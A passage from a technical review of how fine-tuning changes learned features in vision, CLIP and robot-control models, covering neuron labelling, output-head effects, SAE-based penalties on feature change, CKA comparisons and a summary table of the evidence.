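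To see what the models represented, Dorszewski and colleagues labelled each of the 768 output neurons in every layer's MLP with the common English word that best matched the photographs that activated it most. After fine-tuning, the late layers had fewer distinct labels. Fine-tuning on blood cell images increased the share of neurons labelled with colours and textures, and reduced the shares labelled with objects, activities and living things.

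Training on bird images hardly changed the categories of neuron labels in DINOv2 and the model pretrained on labelled photographs. In CLIP, many more late-layer neurons acquired labels for plants and animals, but its accuracy was the lowest, at 80 per cent, compared with 87 for DINOv2 and 84 for the labelled-photograph model. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that the other two models could already tell animals apart. Training on images of blood cells, which resemble nothing in the pretraining photographs, caused larger shifts in all three models.

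The learning rate doesn't explain CLIP's larger shift, because CLIP and DINOv2 used the same rate and the third model's was ten times as high. Prior knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation, but the comparison covers only three models, and their pretraining differed in both method and data.

The labels are a coarse measure of features. As in Zhou and colleagues' study of single units, a neuron's label can change when a feature has only rotated. Features can also change without affecting the category totals. DINOv2 could have exchanged "elephant" for "sparrow", for example, because both belong to the same category. The researchers also labelled the blood-cell models using ordinary photographs, so a new detector for the shape of a cell nucleus might respond to purple or spotted things and be counted as a colour or texture. The study shows that the amount of change depends on the model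 and the task, but it doesn't distinguish between reuse, rotation and new directions.

### The form of the output

Two fine-tuning runs can train a model on the same task but require different kinds of output. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning a camera image and an instruction into movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared two of these models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Both were built on a 32-layer language model and fine-tuned on the same simulated tasks. OpenVLA picks each movement from 256 numbered options, much as a language model picks a word, while OpenVLA-OFT has an output head that predicts the movement as continuous numbers.

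Grant and colleagues gave both models the same images and computed the cosine between their average activations at each layer. They then did the same for four OpenVLA-OFT models trained on different sets of tasks.

| Layer | Different output head, same tasks | Same output head, different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 0.997 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917 to 0.938 | 0.973 to 0.992 |

At the last layer, the average activations of the models with different heads were about 20 to 24 degrees apart, compared with 7 to 13 degrees for the models with different tasks. Grant and colleagues conclude that the head reshapes late layers more than the choice of tasks does. We would expect something like this from Ren's formula, because the head's weights set the direction in which errors push the activations.

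But besides having a different head, OpenVLA-OFT lets each position attend to later ones, which a standard language model does not. The four sets of tasks all came from one robot simulator, so they may have been too similar to show the effect of a real change of task. The cosine between averages is also a poor measure of change in individual features, as it was in Nadipalli's study of BERT. Training OpenVLA-OFT twice on the same tasks and comparing the two models would provide the missing measure of how much runs differ by chance.

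*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) pretrained a robot model with several kinds of head at once, so that its shared features could not specialise for one. After fine-tuning with one of those heads, the model's task success was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher than that of a model pretrained with that head alone. This fits the idea that a head shapes the features behind it, though the experiment did not measure the features.

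### Penalties on feature change

A developer can also limit the change directly, which gives the best available evidence on how much of it a task needs. In the method that Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT, the SAE trained on the original CLIP stays frozen and supplies two penalties during fine-tuning:

L = L_task + λ₁ ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖² + λ₂ (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ) |s′ₖ|

Δr is the change in CLIP's final representation of an image, Δs is the change in the values of the p latents, and s′ₖ is the value of latent k after the change. The mask mₖ is 1 if that latent was active on the image in the original model and 0 otherwise. The first penalty discourages changes that the old dictionary cannot express, and the second discourages latents from activating on images where they were previously inactive. In a TopK SAE like this one, a latent can usually drop out only if another replaces it, so the second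 penalty also discourages latents from dropping out. A latent that was already active can grow or shrink freely.

Morelli and colleagues compared SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT (which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models), and a simple penalty on ‖Δr‖². The last two columns show accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on four altered or harder versions of it.

| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Latents kept | Entropy | ImageNet | Altered versions |
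|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 2.67 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 2.66 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Simple penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.60 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.36 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether two models treat the same images as similar to one another. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' activations for the same images, with the averages subtracted, its linear form is

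CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating all of Y or multiplying it by a constant leaves the result unchanged. This helps with the low figure of 0.19 for the latents kept in ordinary fine-tuning, which a rotation alone could produce. A rigid rotation of the whole space would have left CKA at 1, and it fell to 0.40, so something else must have happened too. Uneven stretching, new directions or the loss of old features could all have contributed.

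Entropy measures how evenly the activation is spread over the latents. If Morelli and colleagues used natural logarithms, 2.63 corresponds to about 14 equally strong latents and 2.36 to about 11. SAE-FT therefore kept most latents and concentrated the activation on fewer of them. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its schooner latent was the strongest and its pirate ship latent the second strongest. After SAE-FT, both were still active but in the opposite order, which is a clear case of reuse.

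The restricted models changed far less than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones and were at least as accurate, so most of the change in ordinary fine-tuning was evidently unnecessary for this task. The ordinary loss doesn't reward a network for keeping features that the new labels don't require. A common outcome of fine-tuning may therefore be weak evidence of what the task requires.

SAE-FT isn't evidence that networks tend to reuse features, because the method penalises the alternatives. The dictionary isn't essential either, since the simple penalty reached nearly the same accuracy. Both penalties apply only to the final representation, so earlier layers could have rotated, moved or replaced their features.

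ImageNet is also an easy case, since CLIP could already name most of the objects. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the original model scored only 8.7 out of 100 on a measure that gives each species equal weight. SAE-FT raised this to 49.6, compared with 48.1 for the simple penalty and 47.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests the old features are still very useful even in an unfamiliar domain. However, the figures for CKA and latents kept come from the ImageNet models, so we don't know how much the features changed on the wildlife task.

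The same pattern appears in robot control. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), ordinary training on demonstrations reduced the CKA between the model's text representations and those of the pretrained model to 0.34. When training anchored the text representations to the pretrained model, the CKA was 0.91. A linear probe also predicted the robot's movements better from the anchored model's activations than from those of any other method tested, explaining up to 60 per cent of the variance at layer 22. The model could thus gain information about actions without losing the arrangement of its text features. CKA was measured only for text, so image features may have changed more.

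### How the conditions compare

The table also includes two conditions from earlier sections, the variety of the training data and the length of training.

| Condition | Observed change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger starting error at the output head | Activations move further and turn more | Good for image networks, where experiments varied the error alone; untested for single features in language models |
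| Reasoning in the training answers | Refusal direction differs more than it does between SFT and ORPO | Moderate; the same ordering in three model families, but the length of the answers also changed |
| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised training | Probably smaller changes | Weak; an argument from the training formula and comparisons between unlike models |
| Pretraining that suits the new task less well | More neurons change category, mostly in late layers | Moderate for the amount of change, weak for its kind |
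| A different form of output | Late layers differ more than they do after a change of tasks | Weak to moderate; attention also differed, and the tasks were similar |
| A penalty on changing the representation | Most latents stay, with no loss of accuracy | Good for CLIP's final layer; says nothing about earlier layers |
| Very uniform training data | A constant offset that reveals the subject | Good for deliberately narrow fine-tuning |
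| Much longer training | Suppressed features eventually fade | Good in an artificial language; the timing in large models is unknown |
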